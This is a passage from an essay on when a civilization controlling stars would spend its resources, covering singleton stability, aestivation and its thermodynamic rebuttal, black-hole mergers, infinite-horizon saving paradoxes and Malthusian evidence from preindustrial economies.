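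It's also unclear whether anyone could enforce a ban for long. A reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, despite the strictest emigration controls in the world, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Enforcing a ban for millions of years would require the same reliable machines that could have supervised the colonies, so a government able to do it would have less reason to want a ban.

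### The cost of having no outside world

An order strong enough to stop competition also stops competition from correcting mistakes. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours may overtake it, and the success of other countries can encourage reform. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would face none of these pressures, and that if it went bad, its whole civilization would too.

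The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global totalitarian state could be more stable than any dictatorship so far. Its elites would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. It could stop innovating without falling behind anyone, and stopping might make it safer, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Hanson also worries that a world government might decay with age, as legal systems, software and firms tend to, and that without competition nothing would replace it.

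A singleton with either problem might still spend its resources rather than hoard them. A stagnant one might spend everything and get little for it, because it never found better uses for its resources. A tyrant who enjoys obedience might even value surveillance for its own sake, and surveillance would then count as spending by the definition used here. Caplan's state might therefore spend its resources, but it would not spend them well.

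Bostrom replies that a singleton needn't resemble a large human bureaucracy. It could contain many independent groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might provide security so quietly that people hardly noticed it. A good singleton could also maintain different societies within its borders, so that people could compare them and learn from the ones that worked.

Dividing a singleton into provinces would preserve some benefits of competition, but only for as long as the central power allowed it. People could move from a bad province to a good one, but they couldn't leave the singleton or see how a different central power might have done. If the central power's rules were mistaken, all the provinces might share the mistake.

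Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting an institution against every source of change except those people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. They add that some permanence may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent later. The power could also increase its stability gradually, starting with a ban on the worst weapons and leaving other matters open to debate. This answers Caplan better than a promise of good rulers, because it doesn't require anyone to get the values right at the start.

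A singleton governed by votes would require its first designers to decide whose votes count and what no vote may change. Allowing too little change could make their errors permanent, while allowing too much could let a later majority abolish the protections or vote to keep building reserves forever. Carlsmith thinks good futures probably need limits on competition, but someone would still have to decide how much change to allow. MacAskill points out that the first owners of star systems might keep them indefinitely, so avoiding a singleton wouldn't necessarily keep the future open either.

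## Waiting for a colder universe before spending

An owner with no rivals and no doubts about what it values might still leave its stars untouched for a very long time. If minds can run on computers, they could need less energy when it is colder. Under Landauer's limit, a joule can erase twice as many bits at half the temperature. The universe is getting colder, so an owner that waits may support far more thought with the same fuel.

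### Whether thought can go on for ever

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) used the same relationship to ask whether life could last for ever in a universe that expands and cools without limit. He assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at a lower temperature would live proportionally more slowly. A person gives off about 200 watts at roughly 300 kelvin, so a one-second moment of awareness uses 200 joules. At 3 kelvin, the same moment would last 100 seconds and use 2 joules.

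Cooling isn't enough by itself, because below some temperature the creature would overheat. Its waste heat falls with the square of its temperature, but the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube. Dyson's remedy was for the creature to hibernate for a growing fraction of the time and keep radiating while it sleeps.

If a creature's temperature and the fraction of time it is awake both fall in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the age of the universe, it has the same number of thoughts each time the universe becomes ten times older. For example, it has as many between 100 billion and 1 trillion years as between 10 billion and 100 billion. Each of these periods takes less than a third of the energy of the one before, so the creature could think forever on about one and a half times the energy it used in the first.

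In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman showed why accelerating expansion defeats this scheme. If dark energy is constant, every observer has a horizon from beyond which no new information can arrive, and the horizon produces faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 10^−30 kelvin. A body can't stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which takes energy. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and any finite store runs out.

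Krauss and Starkman argue that thought must end even if the universe's expansion doesn't accelerate. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every clock eventually breaks, with nobody awake to repair it. A mind with finite memory must also erase old thoughts to make room for new ones. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument holds if the minds are analogue rather than digital computers, but the scheme still fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

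In the long run, an owner of stars has a stock of resources that cannot be replenished, and it has to decide when to use them.

### The case for sleeping first

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that a civilization should settle as much space as it can and then sleep until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, the zoologists' word for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a reason we see no aliens.

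The cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, is now at about 3 kelvin. By their calculation the horizon's radiation sets a floor of 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin. The gain from waiting is the ratio of the two:

3 / (2.67 × 10^−30) ≈ 10^30.

A joule can power at most 3.5 × 10^22 erasures today and about 4 × 10^52 at the temperature floor. The background temperature halves each time cosmic distances double, which takes roughly 12 billion years. Reaching the floor therefore takes about a hundred halvings, or 1.2 trillion years (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion), and waiting longer gains nothing. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at the floor, would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would if converted today.

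No working civilization would get near a factor of 10^30, because its own waste heat would keep it warm. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that fills a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies, and uses up its ordinary matter in 10^33 years, before its protons decay. It would run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin, where each joule could erase about 400,000 times as many bits as at 3 kelvin. A civilization with no such deadline might run at 10^−8 kelvin, below which quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, and gain a factor of about 300 million.

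### Where the entropy goes

Those factors are still enormous, but they depend on an assumption about where a computer's waste goes. Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, replied with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that a civilization would lose nothing by using most of the resources available to it today instead of waiting.

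Their argument starts from entropy, a measure of disorder. Erasing memory passes entropy to the surroundings. A system can absorb entropy until it reaches the most disordered state its energy allows. The amount it can still absorb is its negentropy, and one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature. Hanson (2014) had already made this point to Sandberg in *for the fermi paradox fans*, a mailing list message, writing that energy is conserved but free energy, the part that can still do work, runs short.

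As Bennett and colleagues reconstruct it, the case for waiting assumes a store that supplies energy but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy must then go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the background is colder. But the universe also contains stars, gas and planets at different temperatures, and these can absorb entropy too.

Take two blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, each of which needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. A heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes the entropy into the colder block. This continues until both are at 250 kelvin. If S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max their entropy at the end, the number of bits erased is

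(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

which comes to about 4.7 × 10^25. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation, so the owner gets the same number today or in a trillion years.

Once the blocks have the same temperature, the owner can only use the difference between them and the sky. Here waiting does help. A store with heat capacity C and temperature T_R can erase

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

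bits by cooling to the temperature T of the sky. For the two blocks at 250 kelvin, this is 1.6 × 10^28 bits with the sky at 3 kelvin. If the owner insulates them for about 120 billion years, until the sky is at 0.003 kelvin, it is 1.7 × 10^31, about a thousand times as many. An impatient owner who uses the blocks now and then follows the sky down in small steps gains almost nothing from the later steps. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but cuts the yield of each to a quarter.

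If the owner had left the blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin for those 120 billion years, it could have erased exactly 4.7 × 10^25 more bits under the cold sky. Each bit erased early therefore reduces the number it can erase later by one, not by a thousand or 10^30. The owner does have to avoid releasing heat into a warm sky, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating seed corn.

They think an owner could put off even this stage by building insulated boxes around some of the background radiation and pushing entropy into them, where it would stay under control. Waiting would be worthwhile only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then it would do better to seize more matter, even cold, inert matter that seemed worthless, so their correction gives civilizations another reason to expand.

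Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. The rebuttal looks right as thermodynamics, though Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides' models ignore features of the real background radiation, such as its falling density, and that these could upset both conclusions. Even if the rebuttal is right, most of the computing would still happen later, because the cold sky in the example provides several hundred thousand times as many erasures as the difference between the blocks. An owner that wants as much thought as possible should save that heat, but it can stay active while it waits.

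Patience also helps because real computers lose some negentropy to a kind of friction, and running at half the speed halves the loss per step. Slower steps also leave more time for errors, so there is a best speed, which could be very slow. An owner that ran its computers at that speed would start at once and spend gradually.

### Black holes and merged holdings

A black hole is a colder place to put waste heat than today's sky. Heavier holes are colder, and one with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−17 kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues mention that such a hole will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. An owner living beside one could get some of the benefits of a cold universe now, though the hole's small surface would absorb heat very slowly.

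Black holes can also hold far more entropy than ordinary matter. A hole with the Sun's mass holds about 10^77 bits, compared with roughly 10^58 for the Sun. The capacity grows with the square of the mass, so merging two equal holes doubles their total capacity if no mass escapes.

Wei Dai, whose game of burning galaxies appeared earlier, pointed out that this rewards cooperation. Suppose one owner has three units of mass and another has one. Their separate black holes can hold 9 and 1 units of entropy, or 10 in all, but a combined hole can hold 16. Dai divides the total with the Shapley value, a rule that averages what each owner adds by joining first and by joining second. The larger owner adds 9 if it joins first and 15 if it joins second, so it gets 12. The smaller adds 1 or 7, so it gets 4. Each owner's share is proportional to its mass and larger than what it would have alone.

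If Dai is right, an owner that burns its matter in a race, or spends it on a separate project, also reduces what everyone else could do. He therefore thought a cosmic free-for-all less likely. But a small owner could hold out for more than its share of the mass, because an owner with a tenth of the mass accounts for 19 percent of the total capacity if it joins last. Someone also has to control the merged hole, and partners who quarrel can't simply take their matter back out.

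Moving the matter would use up most of it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization that spread at light speed and sent everything it could back to its home supercluster would deliver 7.7 percent of the reachable mass, or about 2,700 times the supercluster's own mass. Compared with leaving all the matter in clumps as heavy as the supercluster, merging what survived the trip would multiply the total capacity by about 200. The gain would be much smaller if dark matter couldn't fuel the journey.

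The advantage of merging also fades as the universe cools. The sky will eventually be colder than any black hole a supercluster could form, and the number of erasures the sky allows is proportional to the energy an owner has saved.

### What rivals do to a hoard

All these plans require keeping a store of fuel safe for hundreds of billions of years. 80,000 Hours points out in its notes to a podcast interview with Sandberg that a civilization gains nothing from sleeping if it wakes to find that another has used up the energy. Sandberg and colleagues would leave machines on watch, with spare copies in case some fail. The machines would also have to stop impatient members of the sleepers' own civilization from starting early, so the plan needs something close to a singleton as well as resources for defence.

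A civilization that waits would lose some of its resources even if nobody took them, because its stars would keep burning. Starlight carries off so little of a star's mass that the loss hardly matters to an owner that can turn any matter into energy. But hydrogen fusion releases only about 0.7 percent of the mass. An owner with no better source would lose about a tenth of its usable energy by letting a star like the Sun burn, and most of it with the smallest stars, which use up nearly all their hydrogen. *Hidden universal expansion*, which shares an author with the aestivation paper, acknowledges that sleepers ought to have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies, though nobody has seen signs of such work.

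In an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a reader objected that anything that uses matter and energy would spread and displace anything that leaves them unused. Another reader replied that civilisations waiting for a colder universe would first occupy as many solar systems as possible and then hold them, which they could do only if defence is strong enough.

The sleepers' defences would have to be extremely reliable, because each year of waiting gains so little. As the sky cools, the number of erasures a joule of stored energy can power grows by only about 6 percent every billion years. An owner should therefore spend its hoard now if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance of losing it in the next billion years, or six in a billion per century. The earlier example, in which attackers have a one-in-a-million chance per century of gaining a decisive advantage,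 is more than a hundred times above that threshold. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a sleeping civilization wouldn't mind the wait, since no time would seem to pass. Its hoard would still be just as exposed.

In the comments under his 2012 essay on the Eudaimonians and Locusts, Shulman accepted that the need for defence might spoil a plan to extract energy slowly over trillions of years at low temperatures. But he argued that an owner could at least use up its resources quickly on computation. It would then do what it values sooner and leave less for an attacker to take, whereas under the treadmill argument a threatened owner puts off what it values in order to arm.

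How much a civilization loses by hurrying depends on where its waste heat goes. Bennett and colleagues showed that temperature differences within its own territory are worth as much now as later, apart from the extra friction of working fast. Heat that it releases into a 3-kelvin sky could have supported hundreds of thousands of times as many bit erasures if it had been able to wait. Late in the universe, when a civilization's own waste heat sets its temperature, hurrying loses much less. Using energy 10,000 times as fast makes the civilization ten times as warm and leaves it with a tenth of the computation.

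An owner could use up its stars near a dangerous border and save the ones in the interior, where an attack would take longest to arrive. The saved stars would still need a guard, and the owner would have fewer resources left to maintain one.

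## Why an agent with no deadline may never spend

An owner who waits for the universe to cool knows when to stop waiting, because the gains end once the sky reaches its lowest temperature. If the gains never ended, an owner might never spend, even without rivals.

The philosopher John Pollock posed the problem in 1983 with EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). The wine would always be better a day later, so there is no best day to open it. An owner who always waits for a better day never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

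How much the owner loses by opening the bottle depends on how the wine improves. If its quality approaches a limit and reaches 99 percent of it after a century, she can open the bottle then and lose at most 1 percent. But if the wine gets 5 percent better every year without limit, then whenever she opens it, she gives up a wine a thousand times as good that she could have had by waiting another 142 years.

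Cliff Landesman applied the problem to philanthropy in "When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?" (1995). *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) calls his case a realistic variant of such puzzles. Suppose a trust's fund grows by 5 percent a year and the cost of saving a life never changes. Trustees who could save 100 lives today could instead save 105 next year or about 13,150 in a century. If they want to save as many lives as possible, they always have a reason to wait, and if they always act on it, they save nobody.

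### How much to spend each year

A fortune can be spent a little at a time. The best amount to spend each year depends on the return r, the discount rate d, and a number k that describes how fast extra spending loses value. When yearly spending doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a quarter if k is 2, falls to a half if k is 1, and stays the same if k is 0.

In the standard equation for discounting, which Cowen (2007) sets out in *Caring about the Distant Future*, the rate of return equals d plus k times the growth rate of spending. The best plan therefore raises spending by (r − d)/k a year. An agent that spends a fraction s of its wealth each year has wealth, and so spending, that grows at r − s. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

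s = (d + (k − 1)r) / k.

The table shows the result when r is 5 percent.

| k | Discount rate 0 | Discount rate 1 percent | Discount rate 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 percent | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| 1 | nothing | 1 percent | 3 percent |
| 0.5 | no best plan | no best plan | 1 percent |
| 0 | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan |

Many people think the discount rate on other people's welfare should be zero. Ramsey called discounting future enjoyments ethically indefensible (cited in Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern 2018). Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had wanted more dessert.

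Without discounting, the total value of an endless future is usually infinite, which makes plans hard to compare. Ramsey instead added up how far each year's enjoyment falls short of bliss, the most anyone could enjoy, and chose the plan with the smallest total shortfall. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the worth of one more unit of spending, should equal the current shortfall. When k is 2, the shortfall from spending an amount c is proportional to 1/c and one more unit is worth 1/c² on the same scale, so saving should equal spending. An owner who earns 5 percent therefore saves half her income and spends 2.5 percent of her wealth, which matches the formula.

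When k is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same value, so there is no bliss to approach. The formula gives a spending rate of zero, which can't be the best plan because nobody would ever get anything. But every positive rate eventually loses to a lower one. Someone who spends 1 percent of her wealth a year starts with half the spending of someone who spends 2 percent. Her wealth grows faster, though, and after 69 years her spending is permanently higher. Someone who spends half a percent overtakes her 139 years after they start.

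Without discounting, then, the best plan depends almost entirely on k. Asheim and Buchholz's *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice* shows that, in three kinds of economy, any efficient plan in which consumption never falls is the single best plan under some utility function.

The problem is hardest for an agent whose values are linear in resources, so that k is 0. A person's comforts soon lose value as she adds more of them, which gives her a reason to enjoy some now. But if the Eudaimonians care about the number of happy lives, they may value the last billion lives as much as the first, as may trustees counting lives saved or a machine counting paperclips. Such an agent gains nothing by spreading its spending over time. If its discount rate is below 5 percent, it always prefers to wait, and an outside observer can't distinguish it from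 a locust. If the rate is above 5 percent, it spends everything at once.

### The splurge that never comes

A growing population can create the same problem even if each person's enjoyment levels off. *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (Koopmans, 1965) studies an economy in which each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If planners give each generation equal weight, regardless of its size, a best plan exists without discounting, which is to build up capital until consumption per head reaches the highest level the economy can sustain, known as the golden rule level. But if they give each person equal weight and the population never stops growing, there is no best plan.

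Suppose the economy is at the golden rule and the population grows by 1 percent a year, so capital also earns 1 percent. A million people each give up one loaf and invest it. The investment grows as fast as the population, so at any later date it can provide one loaf for everyone alive. After about 700 years, a billion people could each have a loaf. But if the planners wait another century, 2.7 billion people could each have one, so they wait. Koopmans observed that it is always better to put off the reward a little longer. He later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", a phrase quoted in Shiell (2005), *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*.

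If resources can be used to create new people, total value can again grow in proportion to resources. One person soon tires of extra loaves of bread, but a thousand times as many people can enjoy a thousand times as many loaves. A civilization that could always create more happy people would therefore face the same temptation to keep putting off spending, however modest each person's wants.

Koopmans concluded that mathematics restricts which ethical principles anyone can apply to an endless future. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow later accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's related argument that no satisfactory ranking of endless futures treats everyone equally.

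Shiell proposes to forbid any plan in which consumption per head ever falls. Consumption has to drop after a splurge, so the rule bans splurges and removes the reason to save for one. Early generations build up capital, and later ones consume no more than the golden rule allows. This works in Koopmans's economy, where capital earns less as it accumulates. It wouldn't help Landesman's trustees, whose fund always earns 5 percent. They could wait 1,000 years and then spend the yield every year without ever cutting back, but waiting 2,000 years would let them spend more each year.

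### Discounting for risk

Even the risk of losing its wealth may not make an agent spend it. Suppose a linear agent's wealth grows by 5 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything. Each year of waiting multiplies its expected wealth by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so the agent always expects to do better by waiting.

After 1,000 years the expected wealth is about 7 × 10^16 times the original amount, but the chance of still having anything is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The average is so high because in that rare case the agent owns more than 10^21 times what it started with. If the agent never stops waiting, it is certain to lose everything, even though each year's decision to wait raises its expected wealth.

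This risk amounts to a discount rate of 1 percent, which is well below the return, so a linear agent still prefers to save. It would prefer to spend only if the yearly chance of ruin were above 4.8 percent. For agents with more ordinary tastes, the same risk is enough to make them spend. If the disaster would end the agent along with its wealth, then under the formula it should spend 1 percent of its wealth a year when k is 1, and 3 percent when k is 2.

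Cowen adds that, beyond some point, a more distant future may be no more dangerous. Uncertainty about the size of the risk also favours waiting. Suppose the yearly chance of ruin is either 10 percent or 1 percent, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Waiting one year lowers its expected wealth by about 0.8 percent. But after nine years its expected wealth is higher than at the start and keeps rising, because the safer case accounts for more and more of the average. So the agent would spend if it compared only this year with next, but would wait if it looked a decade ahead.

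### Binding oneself in advance

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in purgatory whom God offers two days in heaven for one day in hell. He accepts, and every evening God offers the same deal again, with all the days in heaven postponed until his days in hell are over. Each deal looks good, so he keeps accepting and spends eternity in hell.

They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. Trustees who asked that question would still struggle to decide when to spend. A trustee who was sure that her successors would always wait should spend the fund at once, because otherwise nobody will. But if her successors reason the same way, one of them will spend it soon, so she would do better to wait.

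In another of their stories, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she loses her place in Eden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece seems worth taking whatever she does about the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she must decide piece by piece, and her present choice doesn't affect later ones, rationality requires her to take them all. She could keep her place by binding herself beforehand to stop after the first million. On their view, if she can't bind herself, she loses Eden because she lacks that ability, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that we should reject this defence of standard decision theory.

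In Eve's case, a binding plan also has to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece despite her plan, she would be certain to take infinitely many, provided these chances were independent.

A lapse in discipline could help savers who would otherwise never spend. If each year's trustees had one chance in a thousand of spending the fund out of weakness or boredom, somebody would almost certainly do it eventually, after 1,000 years on average. A machine built to carry out its plans without error would have no such lapses, so its designers would have to give it a date or a condition for spending. Shulman's probes have such a condition, since their instruction takes effect when expansion is over.

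Binding is also unpopular, at least among philanthropists. Only 8 to 10 percent of foundations decide to close, according to the Aspen Institute. However, a foundation intended to last forever can still give away money each year.

A perfect binding device ensures that trustees eventually spend, but their choice of date is still arbitrary. Trustees who bind themselves to spend in year 1,000 would have done better with year 1,001.

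### Settling for good enough

If there is no best date, an agent might accept one that is good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues think this is reasonable when value has an upper limit. With such a limit, someone whom God lets choose any finite lifespan should ask for a very large number of years, which gets her close to it. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, they see no guideline for how many to choose. Two years are better than one, but any number that counts as "enough" is arbitrary.

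A trust that starts with 1 million dollars and grows at 5 percent a year reaches a target of 1 billion in 142 years. The trustees can then earn another 50 million by waiting one more year, and if their values are linear, they have no reason to stop. Trustees who stop because a billion is all they want don't have linear values.

Spending at a steady rate seems a better solution. Trustees who give away 1 percent of the fund each year still see it grow by about 4 percent, so they can help more people every year indefinitely. A lower rate would eventually help more, but these trustees are sure to help some people. If disaster strikes in year 200, they will already have been giving for two centuries. This plan is easy for an owner without rivals, but if an owner followed it while facing a rival committed to expansion, its share of resources would slowly shrink.

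### A last useful date

A physical limit on growth would remove much of the difficulty. If wealth could grow by 5 percent a year for exactly 1,000 years and then not at all, a linear agent with safe property would do best to spend at the end of the 1,000 years, because waiting longer would gain nothing. Cowen, who generally puts growth ahead of immediate relief for the poor, accepts that there would be more reason to redistribute wealth now if the return on investment were permanently zero.

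The date might still be too late to help much. With a 1 percent chance of ruin each year, the agent would again have about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving to year 1,000.

But returns will probably fall gradually, and then risk can end the wait early. A linear agent should spend once the next year's return is lower than that year's chance of losing everything. If the annual return starts at 5 percent and halves every century, an annual risk of 1 percent ends the wait after about 230 years, and a risk of one in a million ends it after about 1,560. Parts of an estate can reach this point at different times, and stars too far behind the frontier to help with expansion would reach it first.

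This combination seems to me the most convincing of the remedies, since it requires no promise and no arbitrary threshold.

 It does depend on the agent being confident that returns really will fall.

### A small chance that growth never ends

Suppose growth has stopped, but a linear agent sees a one in a million chance that its wealth would grow by 5 percent a year forever if it invested again. Over 300 years, that growth would multiply its wealth about 2.3 million times. Investing for 300 years would therefore more than triple its expected wealth, provided it can keep what it has in the meantime.

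The agent can find out without waiting 300 years by investing a tiny part of its wealth for a year and seeing whether that part grows. A theory that makes such a definite prediction delays spending only until the test is over.

A more troublesome possibility is that someone may find a way around the limit at some unknown later date. This remains possible however many years pass without a discovery. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of a discovery that would multiply the agent's resources by 10^15. Each year of waiting then adds a thousand times the agent's present wealth to its expected total. A linear agent would keep waiting even if it had a 99 percent chance of losing everything that year. Cowen similarly argues that theories of the universe that allow infinite value upset the calculation if they have any chance of being true.

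So a small doubt about the limit restores the puzzle, but only for an agent that will accept any odds if the prize is large enough. An agent could ignore chances below, say, one in a billion, but it would then have to justify that cutoff and decide how to treat a thousand separate chances that each fall just below it.

The agent could also have values with an upper limit. If it has already achieved half of the greatest value it recognises, no discovery can do more than double what it has, so a one in a trillion chance of a discovery justifies at most about a one in a trillion risk of losing everything. Almost any real danger would then be enough reason for it to spend.

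Arntzenius and colleagues don't think a rational agent's values must have an upper limit. They imagine a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and they imply that value has no upper bound for him. Few people would keep paying as the odds got worse, which suggests that human values do level off. But someone might create an agent whose values don't level off by building a machine to maximize a total, or by writing a trust deed that requires trustees to do so.

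## What preindustrial economies show about surplus under competition

Arguments about how owners would decide when to use up a star rest on models, because no one has ever faced that decision. The best-documented case of long competition near a real resource limit is farming societies before about 1800. Thomas Malthus offered an explanation in 1798 for why such societies stayed poor. In his account, better farming gives each person more food, so people have more children and fewer of them die. The larger population has to share the same land, where each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and income per head falls back to its old level.

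### How population growth absorbs a gain

The economists Ashraf and Galor (2011) give a simple version in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. Income per worker is

y = (AX/L)^α,

where A is the level of technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α measures how much land matters. Each adult spends a fixed fraction of income on children and consumes the rest.

Suppose 100 adults each earn 100 bushels of grain and put a fifth of it into raising children. Each child takes 20 bushels to raise, so each adult raises one. The model has one parent per child, so the population is steady. A new crop rotation then raises everyone's output by 20 percent. The table shows what follows if α is one half.

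| Generation | Adults | Income per adult (bushels) | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rotation | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| First with it | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Second | 120 | 110 | 1.10 |
| Third | 131 | 105 | 1.05 |
| Fourth | 138 | 102 | 1.02 |
| Eventually | 144 | 100 | 1.00 |

Income always returns to the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children, here 20/0.2, or 100. Technology determines only how many people live at that income.

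People at this income needn't be hungry, since each adult in the example consumes 80 bushels. If they put only a tenth of their income into children, income would settle at 200 and they would consume 180. But a few families who still put in a fifth would have twice as many children as their neighbours at every level of income. If one adult in a thousand put in a fifth at the start and all children copied their parents, these families would make up half the population after ten generations, and income would be falling back towards 100. The treadmill argument applies here with children in place of capital.

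### Whether better farming made people richer

Ashraf and Galor tested Malthus's theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have had more people but not richer ones. They measured land by how much of it people could farm and how well crops grew there. They measured technology by how long ago a region took up farming, because regions that farmed early had a long head start in writing, metalwork and transport.

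In 1500, land that was 1 percent more productive supported 0.58 percent more people per square kilometre, while income per head was only 0.04 percent higher. A 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 percent higher population density and 0.16 percent higher income per head. Neither difference in income was statistically distinguishable from zero. To check whether farming was the cause, Ashraf and Galor also used the number of wild plants and animals that people could have domesticated in each region, which affected when farming began there, and found a stronger effect on population density.

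Ashraf and Galor had income figures for only 31 countries in 1500, and their margin of error doesn't rule out an effect on income of about 0.4 percent for each extra 1 percent of farming history. The figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and Wu (2015) warns in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that Maddison may have partly assumed the stagnation that others then found in his data. Maddison denied this, and Ashraf and Galor got similar results when they accounted for the possibility. Their test supports Malthus on the differences between countries, but it doesn't show how quickly population caught up with a gain.

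England has better records. Gregory Clark, an economic historian who thinks the average person in 1800 was no better off than one in the Stone Age, compiled a series of English building workers' wages starting in the thirteenth century. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) compares this series with population estimates. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and real wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that three centuries had brought no lasting progress.

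The accounts differ on whether productivity grew. Clark's estimates imply that England was no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found an error in a widely used version of his productivity series, which caused a false drop of about 22 percent around 1550. By their estimate, productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800, and was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

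Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimate output per head instead of wages, and find slow growth from as early as 1270. Wu reports that in recent estimates English output per head doubled between 1270 and 1700. That is only 0.16 percent a year, but under strict Malthusian theory even growth this slow shouldn't have lasted.

The number of days people worked may explain part of the gap between wages and output. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that English workers worked far fewer days after the Black Death, returned to their earlier level by the early seventeenth century and then worked even more. A worker with the same daily wage in 1700 as in 1300 could therefore have produced and earned more in a year. Other historians have found much smaller changes in working time.

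### How long a surplus could last

In the numerical example, about half of the remaining gain disappears with each generation. Gains seem to have disappeared much more slowly in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, wages would take 116 years to fall halfway back to their old level if working days varied as Humphries and Weisdorf think, and 354 years if they didn't vary. Two earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years. In the version with constant working days, the data are compatible with income having no effect on population growth.

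With so weak a link, modest progress could keep people well above the old level. In the same model, the logarithm of the wage tends towards

μ/(αγ) + constant,

where μ is productivity growth per decade, α is again the importance of land and γ is how strongly population growth responds to income. With α at 0.49 and γ at 0.09, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6 percent quadruples it. Population is still growing, but never fast enough to catch up. Bouscasse and colleagues think this could explain long periods of prosperity in ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age.

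When progress stops, μ is zero and the wage falls back over several centuries. The owners in the earlier arguments might wait far longer, for millions of years after the last useful invention. English history therefore gives little reason to expect their surplus to last if their numbers respond to income at all.

Settlers on empty land may lose their surplus more abruptly. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models settlers who farm and don't limit their births. They produce more food than they need, sometimes for a long time, and their birth and death rates stay constant. Then food runs short, and within a brief period deaths rise and births fall. A larger territory delays this only a little when growth is steady. If the population doubles every 30 years, twice as much land adds only about 30 years of surplus.

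### Who received the surplus

Elites in poor societies feasted for 5,000 years while the median person stayed at "barely enough", writes the economist Brad DeLong in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) compares how much the elites of 28 societies took with the most they could have taken. It uses social tables, which list the size and income of each class in a society.

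The most that an elite can take depends on average income, because workers who get less than subsistence die. If the average is m times subsistence and a tiny elite takes everything else, the elite's fraction of all income is

1 − 1/m.

If average income is twice subsistence, half of all income is surplus. The surplus share is also the highest possible Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything. Milanovic and colleagues call this ceiling the inequality possibility frontier. They divide a society's actual Gini by the ceiling to get its extraction ratio, so a society with a Gini of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.5 has a ratio of 80 percent.

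According to Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* (2025), elites in many of the societies took about as much as they could, which put those societies close to the inequality frontier. Holland and England moved away from the frontier during their early development. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the study identifies Mughal India in 1750 as the society whose elite extracted the most.

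These figures are evidence against the view that competition near a resource limit leaves no surplus. A Gini of 0.4 is possible only if at least 40 percent of income is above subsistence. The calculation depends on the subsistence level, which is hard to set for a Roman labourer.

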